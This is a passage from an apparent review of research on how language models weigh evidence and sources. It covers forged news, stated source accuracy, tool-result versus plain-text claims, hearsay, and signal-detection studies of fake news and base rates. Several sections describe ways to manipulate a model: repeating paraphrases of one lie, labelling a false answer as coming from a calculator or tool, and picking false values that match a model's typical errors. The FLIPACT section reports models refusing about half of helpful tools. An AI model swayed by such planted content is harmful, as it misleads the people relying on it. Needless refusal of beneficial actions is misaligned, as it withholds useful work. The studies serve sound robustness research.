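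| Model | Answers that flipped | Average number of documents before a flip |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 1.27 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 1.34 |
| Gemini 2.5 (a smaller version) | 63.7% | 1.44 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 1.52 |

Such low averages mean that many of the flips came with the first document. Every flip takes at least one document, so if Llama's average is 1.27, at least 73 percent of its flips took only one. For DeepSeek, the figure is at least 48 percent. About a third of the answers never changed. A pooled chart would show the share of changed answers rising and leveling off at about two-thirds, even if each answer switched once or not at all.

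A yes-or-no answer can change only by switching, so these flips don't show that belief jumped. A model whose confidence fell from 52 to 48 percent would count the same as one whose confidence fell from 95 to 5 percent.

Naphade also replaced the different documents with paraphrases of one document. This flipped more answers, between 70 and 77 percent, although it took more documents on average, from 1.67 for Llama to 2.24 for Gemini. A paraphrase contains no new evidence, so a second copy should not sway an agent that counts evidence properly. The comparison may not be entirely fair, because questions averaged only four or five genuine documents per side, while paraphrases are easy to produce. But the result is worrying because a forger can also reword one lie many times.

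### Genuine scientific results, one at a time

For comparison, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, tested how models respond to evidence that nobody has forged. They gave models 256 hypotheses from each of three areas of biology, for example that a certain drug increases the activity of a certain gene in one type of cancer cell. Half of the hypotheses were supported by an experiment that the models didn't see. The models received up to 16 results from related experiments and stated a probability after each addition.

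The experiments measured changes in belief in decibans, a unit of log-odds. An increase of 10 decibans multiplies the odds by 10, and an increase of 3 roughly doubles them. Positive numbers in the table mean that belief moved toward the truth.

| Model | Average movement after 16 results | Equivalent change from a 50% starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.39 decibans | to 58% |
| Ibis0, classifier version | 3.65 decibans | to 70% |
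| Qwen3 without reasoning | 4.37 decibans | to 73% |

Ibis0 is a version of Qwen3 that the researchers trained to give accurate probabilities. On average, every model they tested moved gradually toward the truth, but the total distance varied by a factor of three between models. Supporting results raised the models' probabilities on average, opposing results lowered them, and most models gave inconclusive results little weight.

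Qwen3 without reasoning changed its beliefs the most and also made the worst forecasts, so larger changes weren't a sign of better judgment. To see why, Igoe and colleagues compared the size of each change in belief with how often the hypotheses turned out to be supported. If a model's log-odds go up by 3 decibans, the real odds of support should also be 3 decibans higher than after a result that changed nothing. For Qwen3, the real odds were only 0.13 decibans higher for each deciban of change, so its changes were about eight times too large. The frontier models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also overreacted, but less. Some of this apparent overreaction is noise, because the researchers sampled each language model's probability only once at each point.

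An overreacting model can still have a smooth average curve, because large moves in opposite directions partly cancel. Averages also hide stretches where the probability doesn't change. When Ibis0 wrote its probability as text without reasoning first, it left the probability exactly the same after 68 percent of new results, so it changed it only about five times over 16 results. The classifier version, which produces a number directly, left its probability the same only 1 percent of the time. Models that write their probabilities used fewer than 100 different values, so small changes in belief may be lost to rounding until enough accumulate to cause a sudden move.

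The version of Ibis0 with the many flat stretches was also the best at changing its belief by the right amount, scoring 0.89 on the measure where Qwen3 scored 0.13 and a perfect model would score 1. A tester who saw its stated probabilities stay the same for several documents and then change could easily mistake a well-calibrated agent for one that trusts in steps.

Igoe and colleagues also checked whether the effects of evidence add up on the log-odds scale. When they showed Qwen3 (without reasoning) a supporting and an opposing result together, its change in belief differed from the sum of the changes each result produced alone by 7.5 decibans, a factor of almost six in the odds. A result's effect could therefore depend heavily on what accompanied it. Training reduced the difference to less than 1 deciban for the versions of Ibis0 that write their probabilities.

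Some of the genuine biology results supported the hypothesis, some opposed it and many were inconclusive, so even a perfect forecaster would have remained unsure about many hypotheses. The fabricated news reports all supported the same conclusion. This difference probably matters a great deal. A forger can leave out everything that disagrees, which may explain part of the difference between a slow drift and a sudden rise.

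## Experiments that vary the source and its stated reliability

An agent often knows something about where a document came from, and it may have a figure for how often that source is right. Several experiments from 2026 change only the source of a claim to test whether models adjust their trust to match.

### What a stated accuracy is worth

Suppose a predictor picks one of four answers to a question. It is correct with probability r, and when it is wrong, it is equally likely to pick any of the three wrong answers. If B is the right answer, the predictor picks B with probability r. If another answer is right, it picks B with probability (1 − r)/3. Hearing that it picked B should therefore shift the log-odds of B by

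log(3r/(1 − r))

The shift is ln 57, or 4.04, for a predictor that is right 95 percent of the time, and ln 3, or 1.10, for one that is right half the time. A predictor with 25 percent accuracy is guessing, so the shift is zero. When accuracy is below 25 percent, a predictor's choice of B is evidence against B, and at 5 percent accuracy the shift is −1.85. Someone who thought B was 50 percent likely should move to 98 percent if the 95 percent predictor chooses B, and to 75 percent if the 50 percent predictor does. They should stay at 50 percent if the guesser chooses B, and drop to 14 percent if the 5 percent predictor does.

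### A response that is almost flat

In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) compared three small reasoning models (Qwen 3.5 2B, Gemma 4 E2B and SmolLM3 3B) with this benchmark, using 800 multiple-choice questions for each model. A hint after the question said that a professor, "my friend" or "my dog" thought a particular answer was right. To measure how likely a model was to choose that answer, they had it reason through the same question 200 or 500 times, with and without the hint.

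The professor's opinion raised the log-odds of the suggested answer by an average of 3.86 in Qwen and 3.42 in Gemma. The dog's opinion raised them by 2.40 in Qwen and 2.08 in Gemma, which multiplies the odds by about 11 and 8. The friend's opinion had almost the same effect as the dog's.

For each source, the average shift was nearly the same whether the model had chosen the answer 10 percent or 90 percent of the time without the hint. But the shift varied a lot between questions. The friend and the dog tended to have large effects on the same questions, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.89.

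The researchers then replaced the professor and the dog with "an independent predictor" and stated its accuracy. Each model answered the same 200 questions at nine stated accuracies. Without any prediction, both models chose the answer at issue 49 percent of the time.

| Stated accuracy | Correct shift | Qwen's shift | Gemma's shift | Qwen chose the answer | Gemma chose the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
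| 0% | −∞ | 2.00 | 1.72 | 79% | 73% |
| 1% | −3.50 | 2.83 | 1.68 | 86% | 73% |
| 5% | −1.85 | 2.53 | 1.52 | 84% | 71% |
| 25% | 0 | 2.70 | 1.59 | 85% | 72% |
| 50% | 1.10 | 2.89 | 1.61 | 87% | 72% |
| 75% | 2.20 | 3.30 | 1.68 | 90% | 73% |
| 95% | 4.04 | 3.99 | 1.91 | 94% | 75% |
| 99% | 5.69 | 4.31 | 1.95 | 95% | 76% |
| 100% | ∞ | 4.41 | 2.10 | 96% | 78% |

Both models became much more likely to choose a predictor's answer even when the prompt said the predictor was always wrong. As the stated accuracy rises from 5 to 95 percent, the shift should increase by 5.89, but Qwen's increased by only 1.46 and Gemma's by 0.40. Whatever accuracy the prompt stated, Gemma's shifts were about the right size for a predictor that was right 60 to 73 percent of the time. Qwen's shift was about right at 95 percent and far too large at lower accuracies.

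Neither curve jumps at any stated accuracy, so the response isn't step-like. The only large change is between no hint and any hint. The models responded to the presence of a prediction but only slightly to its stated accuracy. With such a model, neither a forger who claimed a better track record nor an operator who labeled every record with an honest reliability figure would gain much. Part of the flatness at the top comes from the method, since 200 samples can't show log-odds above about 6, but that can't explain the positive shifts at and below 25 percent.

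The models could move away from an answer. When the hint was that a professor thought the answer was *not* B, the log-odds of B fell by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. They apparently didn't work out that when a source with 5 percent accuracy predicts B, the answer is probably not B.

Describing the source in words reduced the hint's influence more than giving its reliability as a number. When the hint came from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you", both models still shifted toward it on average, but by only 0.44. The shift varied widely between questions and was often negative. In the reasoning that Guo and colleagues examined, a model sometimes rejected the hint because of the malicious intent and sometimes treated the hint as an instruction.

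They also put the hints inside a mock web page and added a warning that the excerpt was untrusted and that the model shouldn't rely on its answer. The warning reduced the professor's effect from 3.67 to 1.71 in Qwen and from 3.60 to 2.06 in Gemma. A model that fully followed the warning would have shown no shift.

One possible cause is training that rewards models for agreeing with users. Guo and colleagues trained a small network on an artificial task with two sources, one informative and one useless, and gave it the same reward for following either. After training, even the useless source shifted the network's answers substantially. The researchers had no access to the language models' training, so they couldn't test whether it had the same effect. The language models were also small by current standards, at 2 to 4 billion parameters. Running larger ones hundreds of times per question would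 have been too expensive. Larger models may use stated accuracies better.

### Assessing a source or ignoring it

More capable models showed a different pattern in an experiment from *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026). Two urns contain red and blue chips in opposite proportions, and the model has to judge which urn someone has drawn from. The model is shown one chip, and then another participant reports the color of a second. The participant tells the truth 80 percent of the time, but the model isn't told this and has to estimate how reliable the participant is.

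If a share p of the chips in the red urn are red, and the participant is truthful with probability q, a report of "red" should shift the log-odds of the red urn by

log[((1 − p) + q(2p − 1)) / (p − q(2p − 1))]

Suppose p is 0.7. A red chip that the model sees for itself should shift the log-odds by 0.85. A report of red should shift them by 0.49 if the participant is truthful 80 percent of the time, by 0.16 at 60 percent, and not at all at 50 percent, when the report is no more informative than a coin toss.

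In many sessions the models stated a reliability of exactly 0.5, and nearly all their other values were above 0.6. An agent that distrusted people by degrees would sometimes state 0.55 or 0.6, but at most 1.4 percent of any model's sessions had a value above 0.5 and no higher than 0.6. That range includes 0.6 itself, so a preference for round numbers doesn't explain the gap. The prompt had defined 0.5 as "no information", which might have encouraged models to use it. When the researchers removed the definition, models chose 0.5 less often, but 11.7 percent of sessions still had exactly that value and none fell between 0.5 and 0.6.

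The table gives the share of 660 sessions for each model. A range means the researchers ran the model at both low and high reasoning effort.

| Model | Ignored the report (0.5) | In between | Trusted it fully (1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 30 to 31% | 63% | 6 to 7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 33 to 39% | 1 to 2% | 59 to 66% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73% | 27% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8 to 23% | 77 to 92% | 0 to 1% |
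| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 93 to 98% | 2 to 7% |

Terra treated each report as either worthless or certain, while Opus never ignored a report. A safety filter stopped 54 percent of the sessions with a sixth model, Claude Fable 5.1, before the model could answer.

Arnold and colleagues interpret this as two decisions. The model first decides whether to assess the participant at all, and only then how far to trust them. If it ignores a share π of reports and gives the rest an average reliability of d, its average trust is

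(1 − π)d + 0.5π

A model's average trust in a source can therefore fall because it ignores some reports entirely, even if it doesn't discount the others. Luna at high effort ignored 46 percent of reports from participants the prompt described as Black and 9 percent from those it described as white. In the reports it did assess, it trusted Black participants slightly more, at 0.85 against 0.81. Its average trust was still lower for Black participants, at 0.69 against 0.78, entirely because it ignored more of their reports.

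The chips and reports were the same, so the evidence didn't justify the difference. Irrelevant descriptions such as "left-handed" also made models ignore participants more often than no description did. Luna at high effort ignored 67 percent of reports from "an Indigenous participant". The racial difference varied with the model and the description. Terra ignored white participants more often than Black ones, and Haiku and Sonnet showed no clear difference when the description also gave a person's sex and status.

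Arnold and colleagues attribute the racial difference to training that discourages models from using protected attributes. Luna often wrote that it wasn't taking a participant's race into account and then set the reliability to 0.5, which means ignoring the participant's report as well. But the most common explanation across models was that the participant had no track record, and it accompanied values anywhere from 0.5 to 1.0. The written reasons may therefore not have determined the number.

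Warning Luna, at low effort, that the participant's reports "are not always accurate" made its judgments worse. The warning is true of someone who is right 80 percent of the time, so the best answer was still 0.8. When Luna did assess a participant, the reliability it gave fell only from 0.83 to 0.77, but the share of reports it ignored rose from 34 to 72 percent for Black participants and from 13 to 37 percent for white ones. For Black participants, these figures imply that average trust fell from about 0.72 to 0.58. It would have fallen only to 0.68 if the share of ignored reports had stayed at 34 percent. When told to treat the description as irrelevant, the model ignored between 63 and 93 percent of each group's reports. Scoring the models over repeated rounds and showing them whether each report was true worked much better.

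If agents treat documents in the same way, a general warning about forged certificates could make an agent stricter without improving its sensitivity.

The contrast with the small models in the hint experiment may arise partly because the two studies asked different questions. Guo and colleagues stated the source's accuracy and looked only at the model's answer. Arnold and colleagues withheld the accuracy and asked the model to estimate it, which gave it an obvious way to opt out. The models had trouble choosing that number, but in all but one configuration they then combined it with the other evidence almost exactly as the formula requires.

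### Tool results and plain text

Agents receive much of their information as tool results, the output a program returns when the agent calls it. Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, tested whether the same claim is more convincing in that form. Claude Opus 5 had to choose an item's color code from three options or abstain. A record in the conversation gave a code that was usually wrong, but the model had no way of knowing that.

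| Where the false code appeared | Study 1, August 9 | Study 2, August 13 | Study 3, August 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 of 24 | | |
| An earlier message from the model | 0 of 22 | 0 of 24 | |
| A tool result | 14 of 24 | 7 of 24 | 57 of 60 |
| A tool result marked "unchecked" | 15 of 24 | | |
| Plain text in the user's message | | | 60 of 60 |

The entries show how often the model gave the false code. In the first two studies, the tool result was far more convincing than an earlier statement in the model's own voice. This is worrying for agents that save their own notes, because an unverified guess can come back later as a tool result and look like a verified fact.

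In the third study, the user announced two records in advance, one in a tool result and one in ordinary text, and told the model to inspect both. Bronder had registered a prediction that a false code would be more convincing in the tool result. The results didn't support this, because the model accepted the code every time it appeared in the text. The two forms may still differ in how convincing they are, since the tool result couldn't have beaten 100 percent acceptance. But the study shows that a claim doesn't need to be in a tool result to be accepted. The user's instruction to inspect a record may matter more than the record's format.

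The "unchecked" label didn't reduce acceptance of false codes in the first study, but it may have made the model more cautious in general. The study included 12 trials for each format in which the record's code was correct. The model gave the correct code in 11 of them without the label and in 3 with it. The model had no way to tell these trials from the others, so it makes sense to combine them. Across all 36 trials for each format, the model followed the record in 25 without the label and 18 with it, a gap that chance could produce in so small a sample. The labeled version also added nine other fields and changed the order of the fields, so any effect might not come from the word "unchecked".

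Acceptance of the tool result halved between August 9 and August 13, although the model and settings were nominally the same. Acceptance also depended on the code itself, with the model in the first study accepting the false code SABLE in 8 of 8 trials and AMBER in 2 of 8. With variation this large, a few trials on a single day can't establish an acceptance rate, let alone the shape of a curve.

These results cover one model and one artificial task. Accepting the code may also have been reasonable, since the model was asked to find a code and nothing in the conversation contradicted this one. In a separate run, the model could check the answer with a reliable tool and never gave a false code.

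### Whether one trust score is enough

The simplest way to describe an agent's trust is to give each source a single score, which determines how far any claim from that source shifts the agent's belief. The nearly constant shifts in the hint experiment fit this description on average. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, show that even a perfect reasoner could use such a score only under a special condition. For a source that is right with probability r, a report of the value v should shift the log-odds of v against the true alternative by

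log(r/(1 − r)) − log(ν)

where ν is the chance that a mistaken report would be v. If mistakes are spread evenly over every wrong answer, ν is a constant and one score is enough. With four options it is 1/3, which gives the benchmark above.

When a source's errors aren't spread evenly over the possible false values, it deserves different trust for different claims. Suppose a calculator is right 90 percent of the time and shows 137. If only one in a thousand of its mistakes comes out as 137, the shift in log-odds should be 9.1. If half of them do, it should be 2.9. Forged claims aren't spread evenly, because a forger picks a false value that serves their purpose. For example, a supplier who invents a pressure rating will choose one that meets the buyer's requirement.

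Kawada and Kellis then ran more than ten million trials on twelve open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. In most trials, a user or a tool proposed an answer to a problem. The models' trust depended on several things a score for the source would leave out.

Each model tends to give a particular wrong answer to a given arithmetic problem, and it was more likely to accept that answer from an outside source than a similar wrong answer. The largest Gemma model accepted its own typical error 65 percent of the time and comparable errors 6 percent of the time. Forgers could exploit this by choosing false answers that match the model's typical errors.

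The experiments also measured how much of a model's earlier belief survived. A perfect reasoner adds the new evidence to its full existing log-odds, which gives the earlier belief a weight of 1. In nine models doing arithmetic, this weight was between 0.30 and 0.85 when the proposed answer came from a user, but between 0.00 and 0.44 when it came from a tool. For one Gemma model, the weight was 0.60 with a user and zero with a tool. A model with a weight of zero would accept a tool's answer just as readily whether it had initially rated that answer likely or absurd.

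In the hint experiment, by contrast, Guo and colleagues found weights of 0.92 to 1.09, close to the ideal. Their models reasoned at length before answering, while Kawada and Kellis measured the probability of each answer directly in the answer slot. Reasoning may therefore help a model keep its own view, but the models and tasks also differed, and neither study isolated the effect of reasoning.

Wording mattered too. "My calculator showed 137" was more convincing than "I believe the answer is 137" in all nine models, with a median difference of 18 percentage points. Both sentences came from the user, so anyone who can write to the agent could make a false answer more convincing by attributing it to a calculator.

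The value of a source also depends on how good the model is without it. Let G be the model's accuracy alone, P₊ its accuracy after a correct suggestion, and P₋ its accuracy after a wrong one. Using the source helps only if its reliability is above

(G − P₋)/(P₊ − P₋)

provided that correct suggestions help more than wrong ones. For example, a model that is right 80 percent of the time alone, 98 percent after correct suggestions and 40 percent after wrong ones should use only sources that are right more than 69 percent of the time. In the experiments, a suggestion that was slightly wrong raised accuracy from 0.4 to 15.6 percent on problems that the models could hardly ever solve, and cut it from 76 to 22 percent on problems that they usually could. No rule that looks only at the source can be right in both cases.

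The most troubling result is that models adopted wrong suggestions even when they could check them. Kawada and Kellis first asked models to judge invalid solutions to logic puzzles, where a solution must satisfy a list of conditions. When they had room to work through the conditions, eleven of the twelve models rejected at least 90 percent of these solutions. When Kawada and Kellis then presented the same solutions as suggestions, the models adopted 93 to 100 percent of the ones they had rejected. Most models did almost no reasoning before answering when given a suggestion. The largest Gemma model was the exception on science problems, where it adopted 45 percent of wrong suggestions when it reasoned briefly and 21 percent when it reasoned longest.

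### Hearsay and how firmly a belief holds

A trust score should at least make a weaker source produce a smaller change in the same direction. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, tested this with everyday situations. For example, wet ground and open umbrellas suggest rain, but less so after we learn of a water-splashing festival nearby. Jhang introduced the extra information with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". Fifteen language model configurations stated a probability before and after reading it.

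When the prompt presented the information as fact, the probabilities moved in the right direction by an average of 16 to 29 points, depending on the configuration. Presenting it as hearsay reduced the movement by 2 to 9 points in 13 of the 15 configurations and made no clear difference in the other two. GPT-6.1 Sol's probabilities, for example, moved by an average of 25 points for a fact and 20 for hearsay. The right discount is unknown because the dataset records only which way each piece of information should move the probability.

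The reduction, though, depended on the model and on whether the information was supporting or opposing. In OLMo-2, hearsay cut the effect of supporting information from 14.4 to 4.7 points but left the effect of opposing information at about 26. In GPT-6.1 Sol, it cut the effect of supporting information only from 25.9 to 23.3 points, and that of opposing information from 24.7 to 16.5. Jhang noticed these differences only after seeing the results, so they need testing again. In the seven configurations that ran locally or through a command-line program, hearsay also made the probability move in the wrong direction more often, whereas a lower trust score would only shrink the movement. In OLMo-2, the share of such cases rose from 16 to 22 percent.

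Even a score that predicted the movement correctly would leave out how firmly the model holds its new belief. Someone who has seen one head in two coin tosses and someone who has seen 20 in 40 should both expect heads with a probability of 50 percent. After one more head, the first should move to 60 percent and the second only to 51. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, call the current prediction the content of a belief, and the number of new observations it is worth its weight. They measure the weight by adding m new tosses and calculating

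w = m·a/S

where a is how strongly the prediction still follows the old evidence and S is how strongly it follows the new. If 16 new tosses leave the old evidence with four times the influence of the new, the old evidence is worth 64 tosses.

Li and colleagues gave nine open models, from 8 to 397 billion parameters, the results of 64 coin tosses. The results should count as 64 tosses whether a model reads the full sequence or only the total number of heads and tails. Depending on the model, they counted as between 20 and 53 tosses when given as a sequence and between 9 and 151 when given as a total. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. The weight also depended on the question. When a source told a model the coin's probability of heads, no later evidence changed the model's answer to one question. For another question with the same correct answer, the source's claim counted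 as 54 tosses.

The weight an agent gives a forged certificate determines how easily later evidence can correct the mistake. Two agents could be equally confident that a valve is safe, but one might change its mind after a single failed test while the other ignored ten. Li and colleagues found that the form of the evidence mattered much less when a model first reasoned and wrote down the counts. The model then treated 64 tosses as worth between 58 and 67, whichever form the evidence took. But it relied on the count it had written even when that count was wrong.

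## Signal detection measurements in people and language models

Psychologists who study fake news also need to know whether training makes people better at spotting fakes or only stricter, and some now use signal detection theory to find out.

### Fake news and general suspicion

In *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*, Batailler, Brannon and colleagues reanalyzed experiments in which people judged the accuracy of real and fake headlines. They calculated how well people could tell the two apart (sensitivity, or d') and how reluctant people were to call any headline real (criterion, or c).

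One of the original papers had concluded that people fall for fake news more through lazy thinking than through political bias. The reanalysis found that both matter. People who did better on a test of reflective thinking had higher sensitivity. Political loyalty affected the criterion, because people more readily accepted headlines that suited their politics, whether real or fake. Reflective people showed this bias as strongly as everyone else.

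Seeing a headline beforehand made people more willing to call it real, whether or not it was. In one of two experiments, and in the pooled data, it also made them worse at telling real headlines from fake ones. Both effects may help a forger who repeats a false claim.

The distinction matters most in teaching people to resist misinformation. *Bad News* and *Go Viral!* are online games that show players the techniques behind fake news, such as impersonating people and spreading conspiracy theories. Their designers call this inoculation, and early studies reported that players believed fake news less after playing. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalyzed five of these studies, including the ratings of true news, in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*.

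In the table, discrimination is the chance that a person rates a random true item above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Bias runs from −1 to 1, and a higher number means a stronger tendency to rate everything as false.

| Experiment | People | Discrimination, before and after | Bias, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bad News*, first large study | 13,564 | 0.88, 0.91 | −0.09, 0.04 |
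| *Bad News*, 2020 trial | 96 | 0.73, 0.75 | 0.07, 0.24 |
| Tetris, same 2020 trial | 102 | 0.70, 0.71 | 0.03, 0.07 |
| *Bad News*, 2021 trial | 58 | 0.88, 0.88 | −0.16, 0.14 |
| *Go Viral!*, 2021 trial | 151 | 0.86, 0.89 | 0.05, 0.21 |
| Control group, same *Go Viral!* trial | 235 | 0.84, 0.86 | 0.08, 0.11 |

The games made people more suspicious of everything but hardly changed their ability to tell true from false. Discrimination rose by 0.03 among *Go Viral!* players and by 0.02 in the control group.

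The small gain in the first large study may come from its choice of news. Its two true items were that President Trump wanted to build a wall on the Mexican border and that Britain would leave the European Union. Players already rated these at 6.1 out of 7 on average, and general suspicion is unlikely to make people doubt something they have heard many times. It would therefore lower belief only in the fake items, which would look like better discrimination. The 2020 trial used more obscure true items, such as a report of low television ratings for the Super Bowl, and belief in those fell too. A test of agents could go wrong in the same way if its genuine certificates came from famous laboratories and its forgeries from unknown ones.

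*Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) repeated the 2020 trial with four teams of students and 353 participants, using eight true tweets instead of three. After people played the game, their belief in false tweets fell by 0.58 standard deviations and their belief in true ones by 0.51, while their discrimination between the two didn't change.

A larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), reached the opposite conclusion. It combined 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that games and videos improved discrimination without making people more suspicious in general. In *Helping people spot misinformation*, the psychologist Tom Stafford objects that all the data came from the research group that promotes inoculation. He suggests that the experiments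 might share a flaw that a larger sample wouldn't remove, such as fake items with unrealistically clear warning signs. He also describes an independent 2024 study that again found more skepticism and no better discrimination.

It is therefore unsettled whether these games improve discrimination. The answer may depend on what the training includes. Leder, Schellinger and colleagues report better results when players also get feedback on practice judgments, in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*. In the urn experiment described earlier, feedback also helped a language model more than a general warning did.

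### Truth-default theory

The communication researcher Timothy Levine set out truth-default theory in 2014 to explain why people believe so many lies. According to Levine, people normally accept what others tell them without considering that it might be false. They consider it only after a trigger, such as an obvious motive to lie, a contradiction, a conflict with known facts or a warning from someone else. Only a strong trigger makes them suspicious enough to examine the evidence. If Levine is right, trust should respond in something like a step, because small flaws in a story have no effect until one is serious enough to arouse suspicion.

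People in lie detection experiments tend to believe what they are told. A 2006 review by Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo found that people correctly judged 61 percent of true statements and 47 percent of lies. If we count believing a true statement as a hit, these averages give a d' of only 0.2 and a c of −0.18, which is slightly lenient. Believing everyone works well when lies are rare. If 5 percent of statements are lies, someone who believes everything is right 95 percent of the time, while someone with the review's average rates is right 60 percent of the time.

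A lenient criterion doesn't show that people fail to consider deception, though, because people in these experiments know they are supposed to look for lies, which is itself a trigger. In more direct experiments, David Clare and Levine asked people to list their thoughts about what someone had said. Few mentioned honesty or deception unless the researchers had prompted them to think about it.

The psychologist Chris Street has a rival explanation, which is that people usually expect honesty and rely on this expectation when they have little other evidence. When Street and Daniel Richardson led people to expect mostly lies, they leaned toward disbelief. This looks more like the use of a base rate than a default that a trigger switches off, but a defender of Levine could say that being told to expect lies is a strong trigger. Varying the expected share of lies in small steps would help to decide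 between the two accounts, since Street's predicts a gradual change in the criterion and Levine's a sudden one.

Neither theory is about language models, but Levine's suggests a weakness in how researchers test them. A tester who asks an agent whether a certificate is genuine has already raised the possibility of forgery. The agent might never consider forgery while ordering valves, so its answers in the test could make it look more careful than it is.

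### A step in decisions about tools

The clearest step in any of these experiments comes from FLIPACT, a test that Dong and colleagues released in October 2026. Each question describes a physical situation and asks whether using a certain tool would be a wise choice. For example, the room is very dry, the goal is to return it to normal, and someone uses a humidifier. Every situation has a number v for how far it is from normal, and every tool has a number m for how far it moves the situation and in which direction. The evidence score is

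|v| − |v + m|

which is how much closer to normal the tool brings the situation. If a very dry room is at −2 and a humidifier adds 2, the score is +2. An industrial dehumidifier that subtracts 3 would leave the room at −5, so its score is −3. The right answer is yes only if the score is above zero. Language models helped to assign the numbers to the tools, and the formula then determined every answer.

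Dong and colleagues put 1,880 such questions to 44 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They fitted each model's answers with the logistic curve

P(yes) = 1/(1 + e^(−a(score − τ)))

where the slope a measures sensitivity and τ, the score at which the model is equally likely to answer yes or no, is the criterion. They could locate τ reliably within the range of scores for 21 models, not counting those tested with step-by-step reasoning. The table gives the median share of yes answers for these models. For comparison, it also shows a logistic curve with a = 0.5 and τ = 2, which are close to typical values.

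| Evidence score | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of 21 models | 14% | 17% | 13% | 40% | 43% | 52% | 46% |
| Logistic curve | 8% | 12% | 18% | 27% | 38% | 50% | 62% |

The logistic curve rises steadily, but the models' rate of yes answers jumps between −1 and 0 and is nearly flat on either side. The jump was statistically significant in 19 of the 21 models, so it doesn't come from averaging different models. No model answered yes reliably more often at +3 than at +1.

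Dong and colleagues also fitted a logistic curve and a simple step, with one rate of yes answers on each side, to some of the situations and used them to predict answers about the rest. The curve predicted reliably better for only 3 of the 21 models. For the others, the step did about as well, though it had a slight advantage because Dong and colleagues chose its position after seeing the same data.

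The step is much smaller than a jump from 0 to 100 percent, because the typical model rejected about half of the helpful tools. These rejections don't seem mainly random, because when Dong and colleagues ran nine of the models again, each repeated at least 93 percent of its answers. Something about the particular tool or situation seems to have mattered, but it wasn't the size of the benefit.

As in the yes-or-no decisions discussed earlier, a step is the right response here. A perfect model would accept every tool that scored above zero and no others. The models wrongly rejected many helpful tools and accepted many that scored exactly zero. Nearly every tool with a negative score pushes the situation the wrong way, while those at zero push it the right way but slightly too far. An ice bath, for example, might turn something slightly hot slightly cold. The jump may therefore show only that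 models notice a tool's direction. When the situation was already normal, however, the median model accepted only 8 percent of tools, so the models didn't accept every useless action.

The flat stretches are harder to interpret. The questions indicate the size of a problem only through words such as "slightly" and "dangerously", and they don't state the strength of the tool at all. When another language model rated the strength of 150 tools, it matched the original rating exactly only two-thirds of the time. Errors in the scores would partly hide any gradual response to size.

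More importantly for forged data, nothing in FLIPACT is fake, so the models can take every description at face value. A higher score means a larger benefit, not stronger evidence that a claim is true. The experiment shows that a model's choices can change in a step when the situation changes from harmful to helpful, but not whether an agent's trust in a certificate would jump as a forger corrected one detail after another.

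### When suspicion is a preference for a word

Eighteen of the 21 models had a positive τ, which suggests that they were too reluctant to act. But a model might also say "no" because it is biased toward that word. To test this, Dong and colleagues asked some models the reverse question, such as whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "no" meant using it. A model that is reluctant to act should then tend to say "yes", while one biased toward the word "no" will keep saying it and appear eager to act.

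If b is the preference for "no" and t is the true threshold for acting, the ordinary question gives τ = t + b and the reverse question gives τ = t − b. For Qwen3.5-27B, the two values were about +3.1 and −3.4, so b was about 3.2 and t was about −0.2. Almost all of the model's apparent caution was therefore a preference for the word "no". The same was true of three of the other 15 models, while the remaining 12 were still reluctant to act after Dong and colleagues removed the preference. A tester who asks whether a certificate is genuine should also ask whether it is forged.

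The criterion varied widely even between similar models. Two releases of Mistral-Small, both with 24 billion parameters, had criteria of +2.2 and −1.1. Across 18 models, the criterion on FLIPACT also had no correlation with the criterion on When2Call, a test of when to call a software tool, although sensitivity on the two tests had a correlation of 0.67. If the same holds for forged data, an agent that is strict about certificates may be lenient about invoices, even if it is good at detecting forgeries of both.

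### How stated base rates move judgments

*Represented but misread*, from November 2026, comes closer to forged data because its models had to judge where a document came from. It tested six open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, each before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The models judged whether a human or an AI had written German chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries. To measure sensitivity, the study compared the probabilities a model gave to the answers "AI" and "human" for each text. This shows whether the model rates AI texts as more likely to be AI-written than human texts, even if it gives every text the same answer.

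In theory, stating a higher share of AI texts should move only the criterion. When the stated share rose from 20 to 80 percent, the criterion moved in 48 of 72 comparisons, always toward answering "AI". In the other 24, the model gave the same answer to nearly every text at both stated shares, so no shift could be detected. The criterion changed by an average of 1.19, and sensitivity by an average of 0.14, in no consistent direction. In the 14 comparisons where the models gave a mixture of answers throughout, the criterion shifted reliably every time and sensitivity only three times. The theory is therefore a good approximation here.

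The models often shifted by the wrong amount. A change from 20 to 80 percent should add ln 16, or 2.77, to the log-odds that any text came from an AI. The models shifted by only 0.18 to 1.40 before post-training, and five of the six shifted by 3.67 to 10.93 afterward.

If a text gives no clue either way, its probability of being AI-written should rise from 20 to 80 percent when the stated share of AI-written texts does. Assuming the shifts are symmetric around 50 percent, the smallest moves the probability only from 48 to 52 percent, while the largest moves it from 0.4 to 99.6 percent. A model that overreacts as much as the largest shift implies could turn a modest change in the stated share into something like a step. If its overreaction were proportional, a change in the share from 40 to 60 percent would move the model's probability from 17 to 83 percent.

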